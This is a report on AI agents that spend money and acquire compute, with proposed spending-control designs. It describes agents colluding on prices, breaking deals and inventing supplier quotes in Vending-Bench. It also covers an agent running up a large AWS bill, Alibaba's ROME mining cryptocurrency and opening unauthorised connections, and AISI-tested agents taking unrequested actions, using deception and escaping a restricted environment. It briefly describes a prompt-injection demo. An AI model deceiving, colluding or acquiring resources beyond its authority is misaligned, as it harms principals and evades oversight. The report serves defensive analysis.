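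Andon Labs' 2026 evidence mostly concerns AI agents competing in the same market. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at one location and can email each other. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a game in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating their prices. Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one.

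Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier it had a lower quote from a competing distributor. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The three September models did not collude, so this behaviour varies a lot between models.

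A spending limit wouldn't catch the price fixing or the invented quotes, because these AI agents didn't have to overspend to do either. Real companies that fixed prices as these agents did would break competition law, and a supplier that signed a contract because of an invented quote might be able to cancel it for misrepresentation.

### Deployed supplier negotiation

Walmart's chatbot has a better record than most of the experiments, probably because it had less freedom. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues describe a pilot that began in Canada in 2021 and covered 89 suppliers of things Walmart uses rather than sells, such as shopping carts. Walmart hoped to reach agreement with 20 percent of them. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent, in an average of 11 days, and saved 1.5 percent on the spending it negotiated. Walmart then extended the system to the United States, Chile and South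 Africa, where the chatbot closed deals with 68 percent of suppliers and saved an average of 3 percent.

The chatbot could only bargain over terms that Walmart's buyers had approved in advance. It couldn't decide that Walmart needed more carts, look for a new supplier or invent a different kind of contract. Luna could do all of these things for its shop. Walmart's results are therefore good evidence that software can negotiate within narrow bounds, but they reveal little about AI agents that choose what to buy.

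Walmart also already did business with these suppliers, and if the chatbot failed to reach a deal, a supplier could normally carry on under its old terms. A first lease for a large block of data-centre space has no old terms to fall back on. Small savings on many existing contracts are a reason to automate those contracts, but they don't justify letting the same system sign such a lease.

### From a shop to a computing facility

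A cheaply built 10 MW phase of a computing facility costs roughly $100 million without its chips, a thousand times Luna's budget. None of the tests above had an AI agent buying compute. Unlike a gift shop, a large computing facility can also require building a substation.

Still, some of these problems would probably carry over to a larger project, where an AI agent could again forget its own policy or record a purchase that never happened. A facility also involves thousands of simultaneous tasks, and Vendo had trouble handling many tasks at once. On this evidence, an AI agent like Luna would be a poor choice to manage the construction of a data centre.

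To sign one big rental contract, an AI agent would have to find a supplier, compare offers, exchange emails and agree terms. Luna already does most of this when it buys candles, and a price a thousand times higher doesn't add many steps. A large company would also pass the supplier's credit check. Luna's failure to make a profit isn't very reassuring, because an AI agent can be bad at business and still sign a contract that binds its principal.

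Shops also have the safeguard of quick feedback, which large projects lack. The baristas saw 120 eggs arrive and complained within days. An order for the wrong switchgear might go unnoticed for two years, by which time most of the money would be committed. The people building the facility could catch the mistake sooner by checking the order itself, but then they would be doing part of the work the AI agent was supposed to take over.

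These businesses are also an unusual sample. Andon Labs chooses the tests and publishes the results, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market as backed by Anthropic. Mistakes such as the crate of useless eggs get more attention than a month of sensible orders, so the public record could easily make AI agents look more careless than they usually are. But people signed Luna's lease and still approve its significant purchases, and nobody knows how Luna would have handled those decisions. The record could therefore also make agents look safer with large sums than they are.

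A simulation could test this without risking real money. Vending-Bench could let its AI agents sign multi-year leases and subtract everything they still owed from their final balance. An AI agent with $15,000 in the bank and $200,000 in rent still due would then finish near the bottom of the ranking instead of the top.

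## Why an AI agent may obtain more compute than its task needs

Unneeded cloud servers are easier to overlook than surplus physical goods because they take up no space at the company renting them, and the first sign of them may be a credit card charge. The reported cases of AI agents running up large compute bills look like ordinary errors by software with overly broad permissions. But some researchers expect another cause to matter more as agents improve. Compute, money and access help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may try to get more of them even if nobody asked it to.

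### Five large servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a volunteer network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet's main routes. On 9 May 2026 an AI agent posted a request to join, reproduced in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026). The agent's user wanted an index of the network and had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire. The members told the agent to read the registration guide.

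InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus equipment to spread traffic between them, so that it could probe the DN42 network at 20 gigabits per second and keep going if a server failed. Most DN42 members use small rented servers, and some of them estimated that one costing $5 a month could have handled the scan. The agent's final bill equaled more than 100 years of rent on such a server.

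The agent created its servers from a template, a file that lists everything AWS should set up. It deployed the template repeatedly, and each deployment added another copy of the whole set. These repeated deployments probably cost more than the original choice of servers. At AWS's list price of roughly $2 an hour each, five such servers cost about $240 a day, less than a twentieth of the bill.

The operator stopped the agent about a day later, after several charges to the card. The bill was $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. Other customers can't count on a similar reduction.

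Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, points out that the only sources for the story are Lan Tian's account and the operator's own claims. Outsiders don't know whether the operator had set any spending alerts. Some DN42 members also tried to mislead the agent and waste its AWS traffic, which may have added to the bill. Still, the agent's behavior looks much more like carelessness than an attempt to accumulate compute, because it described its oversized plans openly and duplicate servers did little for its task.

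### How a credential becomes a purchase

A cloud credential is a secret key that software uses to prove which account it is acting for. When an AI agent sends a command to start a server, the provider checks that the key is genuine, that the account's permissions allow the command, and that the account is within its quotas, such as a maximum number of processors. If all three checks pass, the provider starts the server and begins charging the account.

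The customer accepted the provider's terms when it opened the account, so the command is in effect a purchase order. The provider doesn't check whether the server is worth the money or whether anyone in the finance department knows about it. Permissions also usually specify operations rather than dollar amounts, so the same permission to start servers may cover one small server or fifty large ones. The DN42 operator had given the agent full access to AWS, so in practice the agent could spend as much as the account's quotas and the credit card allowed.

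The operator could stop paying by shutting the servers down. If the agent had instead committed to its five servers for three years at half the hourly price, the operator would have owed about $130,000 even after switching the agent off.

### Why billing data arrives too late

AWS updates the figures in its budgeting tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS warns customers that their costs may pass a threshold before they receive an alert, because it needs time to turn a record of usage into a charge. Customers can set the tool to block new resources when spending passes a threshold, but the block relies on the same delayed figures.

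The possible overspend is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay in the alert. The DN42 agent spent an average of $272 an hour, so with a 12-hour delay it could have exceeded any threshold by about $3,300 before an alert arrived. A person who rents a server or two a week would hardly notice the same delay. AWS logs server-start commands within minutes, as InfoQ notes, so a company that watches commands instead of costs can react much sooner.

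An AI agent can also spend far faster than the one on DN42 did. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises a case study by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour. The agent ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

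Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the agent belonged to a financial-services company and kept trying to repair a corrupted record. Help Net Security gives neither detail and doesn't name the company, so the case study may be an illustration or a composite rather than a real incident. The failure is still plausible, because an AI agent that treats every error as a reason to try again will keep spending until it succeeds or something stops it.

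Thefts provide better evidence of how quickly a valid credential can produce charges. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who use stolen keys to run AI models at a victim's expense. One made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing nearly $1 million. A provider can have trouble telling such a theft from an AI agent's error while the requests are coming in, because the key is valid in both cases.

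| Case | Reported spending | Average per hour | Spent before an alert that takes 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent | $6,531 in about a day | $272 | About $2,200 |
| Thieves using a three-person agency's keys | $14,000 in a day | $583 | About $4,700 |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 in under an hour | $50,000 or more | The whole bill |
| Thief supplying a resale service | Nearly $1 million in under 8 hours | About $125,000 | The whole bill |

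The last column assumes that the money went out at a steady rate. The agency's case comes from InfoQ.

The largest reported figure is much weaker evidence. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* relays an Axios report that a company spent roughly that much on Claude. The story is based on a consultant's description of one unnamed client, which had set no usage limits for its employees. Even if the figure is right, it mainly reflects how people used an unlimited account and is little evidence about AI agents that obtain compute on their own.

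### The argument that resources help with almost any goal

In a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable system would try to acquire resources whatever its goal was, unless its designers took care to prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this idea as "instrumental convergence", meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI agent that proves theorems and one that sells candles could both do more with extra compute, even if neither values compute for its own sake.

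A small calculation shows how this could affect a purchase. Suppose an AI agent has to finish a job by Friday, and each server it rents has an independent 50 percent chance of finishing in time. The job is worth $1,000 to the principal and a server costs $100. The first server adds $500 of expected value, the second $250, the third $125 and the fourth $62.50. The agent should therefore stop at three. (In general, server number *n* adds V × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, where V is the value of the job and p is each server's chance of success, and the agent should stop when this falls below the price.)

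If the principal asks only that the agent finish by Friday and leaves cost out of the goal, price does not affect the agent's decision. The fourth server raises the chance of success from 87.5 to about 93.8 percent, the fifth raises it to about 96.9 percent, and no number of servers raises it to 100. An agent that pursues this goal consistently would keep renting servers until it reached a limit, even though the task is modest.

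In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the broader argument a mathematical form. They proved that, in many simplified decision problems, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open. The result is for agents that choose perfectly, across all possible goals. Developers train AI agents towards a much narrower range of goals, and the agents choose far from perfectly, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how likely a particular product is to rent more servers than its task needs.

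The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes how far the argument that agents will seek resources holds, even for a perfectly rational agent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he considers an agent with randomly chosen desires and finds a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. But more compute usually gives an AI agent more options, so the two positions may be closer on compute purchases than they sound.

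Taking extra resources can also keep an agent from finishing its task, because a surprise bill may lead the principal to shut it down, as the DN42 operator did. A capable agent might therefore rent less than a careless one, or it might try harder to hide its purchases, and we can't tell from the argument for instrumental convergence which is more likely.

### What Alibaba's researchers saw

The case most often cited as real resource-seeking comes from the training of ROME, an AI agent that Alibaba researchers described in *Let It Flow* in December 2025. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. ROME could run code and use other tools in an environment that was meant to be closed.

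Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred across different training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent, ROME, was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that produced the traffic. According to the researchers, it had diverted GPUs from its own training to mining and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, though none of its tasks required either.

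The researchers inferred that the behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning, which had led the agent to take steps useful for some other end. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the traffic occurred. The paper doesn't show that mining raised ROME's reward, that the agent had any plan for the money, or who would have received it. Mining also took compute away from training, which an agent trying to do better at its tasks would have little reason to do. The agent may have repeated something from its training data, or found the behaviour by chance while trying out commands.

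ROME misused chips that Alibaba had already provided and bought nothing, so the case is better evidence of unauthorised use than of an AI agent obtaining more compute. The team added safety training in response and didn't treat the behaviour as an unavoidable result of making the agent more capable.

### Tests and incidents at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured whether AI agents can obtain resources. Its 2025 study *RepliBench* tested models on the tasks they would need to do to copy themselves and keep running, including getting money and compute. The models could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled with identity checks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. By the end of 2025, AISI reported that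 success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent.

The researchers told the models what to do, so these tests measure ability, not whether a model would seek compute without being asked. They do suggest that models' lack of skill is becoming a weaker safeguard.

During AISI's 2026 cybersecurity tests with internet access, agents running on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took actions against real systems that nobody had requested or authorised. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get harmful code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discusses AISI's August report on the tests.

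IST classifies this as "unauthorized resource acquisition", along with that summer's break-ins by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The label is broad, since the agents mostly gained access to other people's systems, and IST doesn't describe any of them buying servers.

One of the Anthropic runs came closer to involving spending. Claude Mythos 5 needed an online account for a security exercise. It tried to get money to pay for part of the registration, failed, and found a free alternative. No one had told it to raise money, but it apparently sought the money only for that step.

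### Whether stronger AI agents will do this more

OpenAI's account of its incident supports the view that capability matters. Earlier models met the same obstacle in the test environment and gave up, according to IST, while the newer ones found a way past it. If the environments were otherwise similar, the difference wasn't due to better permissions. An agent that can work for longer and recover from failures will also reach more situations in which extra money or compute would help.

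People who blame poor configuration can point out that in all the incidents, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. Anthropic had also wrongly told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The behaviour was also rare. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, though many of the other runs may have offered no opportunity for it.

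The agents' configuration explains how they got out better than it explains why they tried. A company that lets an AI agent buy compute has to create some of the same conditions deliberately, because the agent needs internet access to rent a server. Better monitoring would still help a great deal, but the company can't fully remove the opportunity.

IST also concludes that the agents were focused on their tasks and weren't pursuing a broader goal. That is reassuring about secret ambitions, but it isn't evidence against instrumental convergence. Omohundro's argument applies to any agent that wants to finish its task and sees that a resource would help, including one trying to raise a test score.

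A training artefact would be easier to fix than a general tendency. If developers reward an agent only for finishing, they can start deducting the cost of the compute it uses from its reward, and the servers in the Friday example would stop at three. This works only if the deductions cover everything the agent might take. Developers can easily deduct the cost of GPU-hours, but they would have more trouble setting a deduction for using a stranger's account or signing a contract whose bills arrive after the training run ends.

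Error is the better explanation for the cloud bills so far. The DN42 agent and the accounting agent wasted money without advancing their tasks, and a more capable agent would probably have avoided both mistakes. The evaluation incidents are harder to attribute to error, because the agents' unauthorised steps served their tasks and took considerable skill.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

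The two explanations predict different results if researchers give several AI agents the same task, permissions and budget:

| What researchers could observe | If error or poor configuration is the cause | If resource-seeking grows with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded compute as models improve | It falls | It holds steady or rises |
| The agent learns that it has duplicate servers | It shuts them down | It finds a use for them |
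| The task ends | The agent releases the servers or forgets them | It tries to keep them |
| The principal asks what the agent has rented | It answers openly, perhaps with mistakes | It leaves out what it wants to keep |
| The same model with tighter permissions | The problem mostly disappears | The agent looks for another source |

A single row would not be enough to show that an agent was trying to keep its servers. The agent might have left them running because it lost track of them, as Vendo lost track of its orders, so researchers would need to check whether it went on using them. They would also need many runs, since a behaviour that appears once in 23,500 attempts will rarely show up in a test of a hundred.

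The last row needs particular care because an AI agent may get around a restriction without trying to gain resources. IST describes an internal OpenAI model that was told to post results only on Slack, the workplace messaging service, but spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so that it could post its work publicly on GitHub. It gained no compute by doing so. A good test would therefore use a job that the agent can finish comfortably on one small server. If the agent finishes the job and still looks for a second account, neither a bad estimate nor pressure to complete the task would explain the search.

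## How software can enforce spending limits on AI agents

A company can write an AI agent's spending limit into the agent's instructions, build it into the program that runs the agent, or put it in a separate system that holds the key needed to spend. Only the separate system reliably enforces the limit when the agent goes wrong.

### Where the limit sits

The easiest method is to tell the AI agent not to spend more than $20,000. But the model reads that instruction along with supplier emails, web pages and its own notes, and nothing stops the purchase if it forgets or misreads the rule. Luna forgot an attendance policy it had written itself. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites earlier research in which models often exceeded a tight budget stated in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers bill for. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes a similar point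 about approvals. A model can ignore an instruction such as "always ask before deleting", and an attacker's text can override it, so the instruction isn't equivalent to a gate outside the model.

The program around the model can instead check the amount each time the agent uses its payment tool. Because the check is ordinary code, it runs even if the model loses track of the limit. But many AI agents can also run commands and read files. If an agent can reach the card number or cloud key, it can pay without using the tool that contains the check, and it may do so simply to finish its task.

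When a separate system holds the signing key, the AI agent can only send it requests, so the agent's mistakes don't change what the system will sign. If the agent mistakenly asks for $26,000 under a $20,000 limit, the system refuses, and the agent can't make the payment itself because it doesn't have the key.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes what this separation requires for AI agents that pay in cryptocurrency. The component with the signing key reads the recipient and amount from the transaction itself, because the agent's description could be wrong. Any transaction the component can't read goes to a person. The component also keeps the limits and running totals in storage that the agent can't change. Wang states that the guarantee doesn't hold if the agent can reach the signing functions by another route.

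| Where the limit sits | The AI agent forgets the limit | The agent tries to pay by another route | Two copies of the agent buy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The limit fails | The limit fails | The limit fails |
| The agent's own code | The limit holds | The limit fails if the agent can reach the key | The limit fails if each copy keeps its own count |
| Separate system with the only key | The limit holds | The agent has no key to use | The limit holds if both copies draw on one total |

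### From request to purchase

Suppose a company lets an AI agent rent chips but limits the cost of each contract to $25,000 and total exposure across all the agent's contracts to $60,000. Existing contracts account for $30,000 of that exposure. The agent now proposes to rent one H100 for a year at $2.35 an hour, which comes to $20,586, with a quarter of that ($5,146) due at signing.

The steps below follow *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software. The white paper deals with payments, so this report adds the third step to cover contracts that continue after the first payment.

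1. Identify the principal. The system confirms which registered AI agent sent the request and which company it acts for.
2. Read current authority. The system looks up the limits in force now and ignores any copy the agent kept from last week.
3. Compute total exposure. The new contract adds $20,586, not just the $5,146 deposit.
4. Reserve the budget. The system sets aside $20,586 of the remaining $30,000, which leaves $9,414 for other purchases.
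5. Approve or escalate. The contract is below $25,000, so the system can approve it. A larger one would go to a person, with the money still reserved, and the system would check authority again after the person agreed.
6. Issue a single-use permission. It covers this contract only and expires within minutes. The component that signs the contract checks the permission and cancels it as it signs.
7. Record the result. If the supplier accepts, the reservation becomes a commitment. If the supplier refuses, the system releases the money.

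The budget test in the fourth step is a sum:

existing exposure + outstanding reservations + new exposure ≤ current limit

Here that is $30,000 + $0 + $20,586 ≤ $60,000, so the contract fits.

The permission has to apply to the exact deal the system examined. Blackburn and colleagues compute a digest, a short code derived from details such as the payer, payee, bank account, amount and expiry date. Changing any of them produces a different code. In their example, a finance director and a second approver must both approve a $60,000 wire transfer. If someone changes the supplier's bank account after the first approval, the code no longer matches and the approvals have to start again. For the chip rental, the digest should also include the contract length. Otherwise the supplier could extend the contract from one year to three, tripling the cost, without changing the deposit.

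The last step is difficult because a connection can drop just after the order goes out, leaving the system unable to tell whether the supplier received it. Blackburn and colleagues require the system to look up the original order before sending anything again, because simply retrying might rent the chip twice. Wang similarly keeps money reserved after a signed payment has left the system, because the AI agent could still send the payment.

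### Two AI agents buying at once

Blackburn and colleagues give the example of two AI agents that each ask to spend $4,000 when $5,000 remains in a monthly budget. They use it to show why the system has to check the budget and reserve the money in a single step, so that both requests aren't approved. Programmers call such a step atomic, which means no other request can get in between its parts.

| | Separate check and reservation | Atomic reservation |
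|---|---|---|
| Agent A asks for $4,000 | The system sees $5,000 and approves | The system sees $5,000, reserves $4,000 and approves |
| Agent B asks for $4,000 | The system still sees $5,000 and approves | The system sees $1,000 and refuses |
| Result | $8,000 spent, $3,000 over budget | $4,000 spent, $1,000 left |

Each approval in the middle column is correct on the figures the system had, so the overspend comes entirely from the timing. Two people in one office rarely approve purchases within the same second, but a company can run hundreds of copies of an AI agent, which makes simultaneous approvals common. The remedy is to process competing requests one at a time, as databases have done for decades. The short wait does little harm to a purchase that takes days to negotiate.

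A company also has to decide when a reservation ends. Wang's budgets cover a day, a week or a month, and older payments drop out of the totals. This works for one-off payments, but a ten-year lease recorded only as its first rent payment would disappear from every total within a month, with almost all of the rent still to pay. A system that limits total exposure has to keep counting the lease until the company owes nothing more under it.

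The effect of placing several spending limits on one agent depends on how the software combines them. Suppose one rule allows purchases up to $5,000 from anyone, and another allows up to $20,000 from approved suppliers. Under Wang's design, a purchase needs to satisfy only one rule, so the agent may spend up to $20,000 with an approved supplier. Blackburn and colleagues apply every constraint together, which would limit the agent to $5,000. Wang chose the more permissive approach so that a company can grant separate powers for separate jobs, but adding a stricter rule then has no effect while an older, looser one is still active.

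### A limit that changed during the negotiation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a similar failure in an invented case. A company authorises its AI agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Meanwhile, the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in its access-management system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

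A commit-time check tests an agent's current authority and remaining budget at the moment a contract becomes binding. If the price was $16,000, this check would have blocked the deal for exceeding the $10,000 limit, even if nobody had told the agent that the limit had changed. The agent could then have bargained for fewer servers or asked a person for permission.

Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period, during which the principal can still cancel a purchase. Unlike a commit-time check, this works only if someone notices the purchase in time. But if the company discovers after the deal closes that the spending limit was wrong, it can cancel a purchase that a commit-time check would have approved.

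| Control | Company corrects the limit before the deal closes | Company corrects the limit the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Authority checked only at the start | Committed to $16,000 | Committed to $16,000 |
| Commit-time check | No deal | Committed to $16,000 |
| Two-day cooling-off period | Can cancel if someone notices | Can cancel if someone notices |

A company can add a commit-time check on its own, but a cooling-off period needs the seller's agreement. A marketplace can write a cooling-off period into its rules. A cloud provider with other customers waiting for the same chips has little reason to hold them for two days while a buyer reconsiders.

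The same problem can arise after approval if an order waits in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) addresses this by numbering each version of an agent's authority. In the paper's example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41. Before the order goes out, the system responds to new evidence by reducing the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42 without anyone editing a policy. The final gateway rejects the order because it carries the old number, and the order then needs fresh approval. An order for another phase of a computing facility could similarly wait in a queue overnight.

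Even a commit-time check can use old information. To save time, Blackburn and colleagues let the check for low-risk payments use a recent signed copy of the agent's status. If that copy may be up to ten minutes old, a spending limit the company lowered five minutes ago may not have taken effect yet. They require a live lookup for riskier payments, such as large ones or those to a new supplier, and list the delay for other payments as a risk the company accepts. Signing a compute contract should require a live lookup.

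### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An AI agent with a large job often splits it among other AI agents, called sub-agents. If the first agent has a $10,000 spending limit and each sub-agent inherits the full amount, ten sub-agents can spend $100,000.

Ye and Tan prevent this with a conservation rule, under which the sub-agents' budgets may not add up to more than the parent's. They suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent for surprises and dividing the rest according to the expected size of each task:

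sub-agent's budget = (its weight ÷ sum of all weights) × (total budget − reserve)

A $10,000 budget with a 10 percent reserve leaves $9,000 to divide among the sub-agents. If their three tasks are weighted 3, 2 and 1, they get $4,500, $3,000 and $1,500. If one finishes with $500 unspent, that money goes back into a shared pool for the others.

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* prevents authority from growing as one agent delegates to the next. Each agent in the chain gets a budget no larger than its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against it. Muruaga proves that the harm an agent can do therefore never grows along the chain, but the proof considers only one chain at a time. A parent with $10,000 could give two sub-agents $10,000 each, and together they could spend $20,000 without either chain breaking the rule. Preventing that requires a limit on total spending across all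 the branches.

Wang has a spending total that covers an agent and all its sub-agents. The system reserves each sub-agent's limit from what remains of the parent's budget, and it charges every purchase to the parent as well. The charge has to come out of the reservation, or the system would count the same money twice. Sub-agents can create further sub-agents, up to five levels deep, but the whole group's spending stays within the top agent's limit, so an agent can't get a fresh budget by creating a copy of itself. The human principal also has to sign for each new sub-agent.

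This arithmetic works only for spending that passes through the shared system. If a sub-agent has its own cloud login, the cost of its servers won't appear in the parent's total until the bill arrives.

### What researchers have tested

None of these designs has a published test in which AI agents bought compute, or anything else, with real money.

| Design | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Contracts | 70 coding problems, with and without limits | Average use fell from 34,606 to 3,461 tokens |
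| Agent Contracts | 50 research tasks, each shared among three AI agents | Sub-agents' budgets never added up to more than the parent's |
| Bounded Agents | 3,154 cases, many simulating an agent under an attacker's control | Blocked all 544 data-theft cases in one set |
| Shajari's numbered versions | Trading scenarios with a simulated broker | Rejected out-of-date orders |
| AESP | 208 software tests of its components | No published results on security or speed |
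| Provable Authority | None published | None published |

Ye and Tan were responding to an incident in which two AI agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Nobody had set a budget or a stopping rule. In the coding test, the agents with limits had a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and they could see how much they had left. The other agents had no token limit and up to six rounds.

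The test changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the 90 percent saving came from outside enforcement and how much from simply telling the agents their budget. A few runaway cases probably also account for much of the saving, since the standard deviation without limits was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average. The limited agents solved 52.9 percent of the problems, compared with 60 percent for the others. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 70 problems the test could easily have missed a real loss of this size.

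In one research task, an AI agent used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before an outside monitor halted it. The monitor receives a call's token count only after the call finishes, so it can stop the next call but not the one in progress. Purchase orders are easier to control because their prices are known in advance. Compute billed by use is more like the token case, so a company that wants a firm limit has to reserve the most a job could cost before the job starts.

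Muruaga's method best tests whether a limit holds when the agent makes an error. He inserted the harmful action himself after the agent's first legitimate step, rather than relying on a model to fall for an attack, so the outside system had to stop the action without the model's help. On AgentDojo, a well-known set of tests, the success rate fell from between 75 and 100 percent to zero for data theft, from 38.6 to 4 percent for destructive actions, and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for manipulation. The checks took less than a millisecond. But the agents also completed fewer of their legitimate tasks, by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points depending on the settings. A company that sets strict purchasing limits should therefore expect to lose some good purchases too.

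AESP and Provable Authority are proposals whose security hasn't been tested. Wang has published the code and set a testable target of blocking at least 90 percent of unauthorised payments while stopping or escalating no more than 5 percent of legitimate ones. Blackburn and colleagues have a product to sell and report no measurements. Their design is logically sound, but bugs in payment systems tend to appear under heavy use, which a white paper can't reproduce.

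### Restricted cards and payment protocols

A simple way for companies to limit an AI agent's spending is already available: a restricted payment card, often a virtual one. The company can cap each payment or the total, allow only certain merchants, or close the card after one use. The card issuer applies these limits, so it will decline a $7,000 payment on a card capped at $6,000 even if the agent fails to follow its spending instructions.

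But a cap on payments doesn't limit what the company owes. The $5,146 deposit on the chip rental would go through on the same card, and the company would still owe about $15,400. If the issuer declines a cloud bill, the company still owes the provider for the servers it used.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is designed to show merchants and banks that a customer authorised an AI agent's purchase. The customer signs a digital mandate stating what the agent may buy. According to Blackburn and colleagues, the protocol ties the mandate to the contents of the transaction and returns a receipt. They also mention the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, which standardises how AI agents check out, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants verify the agents they deal with.

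Provable Authority is meant to add the purchasing company's side. It would look up the agent's current authority in the same record that governs employees, and reserve the budget before any payment. ChainIT is describing its competitors in this comparison, so it may understate what the other protocols can do. Blackburn and colleagues also cite outside work by Lan and others that adds single-use enforcement to Google's protocol, to stop the same authorisation from working twice when requests arrive together. This suggests that people outside ChainIT also see simultaneous purchases as a problem.

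| | Restricted card | Agent Payments Protocol | Provable Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | Amount, merchant and remaining card limit | Whether the purchase matches what the customer signed | Current authority, remaining budget and exact transaction |
| Who can refuse | Card issuer | Merchant or payment provider | The component that submits the payment |
| Later payments under the contract | Not counted | Counted only if the mandate includes them | Counted only if the company includes them in the amount |
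| Status | In everyday use | Published protocol | Proposal without published tests |

A restricted card is probably enough for small purchases. A company renting compute for a year or more needs a system that also has access to the contract. The company could still give the AI agent a restricted card as a second safeguard.

### What a spending limit can't check

All of these designs compare a number with a limit, so they depend on being given the right number. Wang's system can read the amount directly from a cryptocurrency payment, but a sixty-page data-centre lease has no single amount to read, because the total depends on the rent, the term, the minimum electricity charge, the renewal clause and any guarantee. If the AI agent reads the lease and enters the wrong total, the separate system won't catch the error and can approve a lease that exceeds the limit. The safest approach is to let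 the agent sign only standard contracts for which the company has already worked out how to calculate the total, and send anything else to a person.

A limit on each purchase can also fail, even when the software calculates every amount correctly, if one project is split into many purchases. Muruaga's system can forbid combinations of actions that are harmless on their own, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider. A company could use the same idea to stop an agent from both leasing space and ordering generators for it. But the system remembers actions only within one working session, and building a computing facility takes months. A limit on total exposure across all contracts would still count purchases made in separate sessions.

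Spending limits cannot prevent unwise purchases that fall within them. Muruaga explicitly excludes cases where an AI agent makes a poor choice within its authority, and Blackburn and colleagues do not claim to stop an authorised person from approving a fraudulent invoice. Even a perfectly enforced budget would have let Luna buy too many candles, and it would let an AI agent spend the full amount renting chips that nobody needs.

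The most serious gap in spending limits for compute contracts is that an AI agent can commit the company to a contract without paying anything. If it accepts a landlord's offer by email, the payment system has no record of the lease until the first invoice arrives, perhaps a year later. An agent that negotiates can commit company money through its email account, electronic signature or cloud login just as it can through its card.

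Closing off the official channels may not be enough either, because a supplier's agent can suggest moving the conversation elsewhere. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an AI agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker over Telegram. They recommend letting an agent connect only to services on an approved list.

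A company can apply the same checks to outgoing messages. The AI agent would draft its emails to suppliers, and a separate system would hold any message that might accept an offer until the agent had a permission for that contract. The system will miss some acceptances, because an ordinary phrase such as "that works for us, please go ahead" can be enough to accept an offer. The company can also write into its supplier agreements that no order binds it without a valid permission number. But this protects the company only against suppliers that have signed such an agreement or know about the rule, which may not include a landlord negotiating a first lease.

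## Approval, separation of duties and audit inside the organisation

Software can stop an AI agent from signing a contract that breaks a limit, but it can't determine whether the company needs the contract. Organisations leave that judgement to people, and they divide the work of buying so that no one person can lose the money through a mistake or dishonesty. This works only if those people read what they approve and don't all make the same mistakes. Both conditions are less likely to hold when AI agents do most of the buying.

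### One model in several roles

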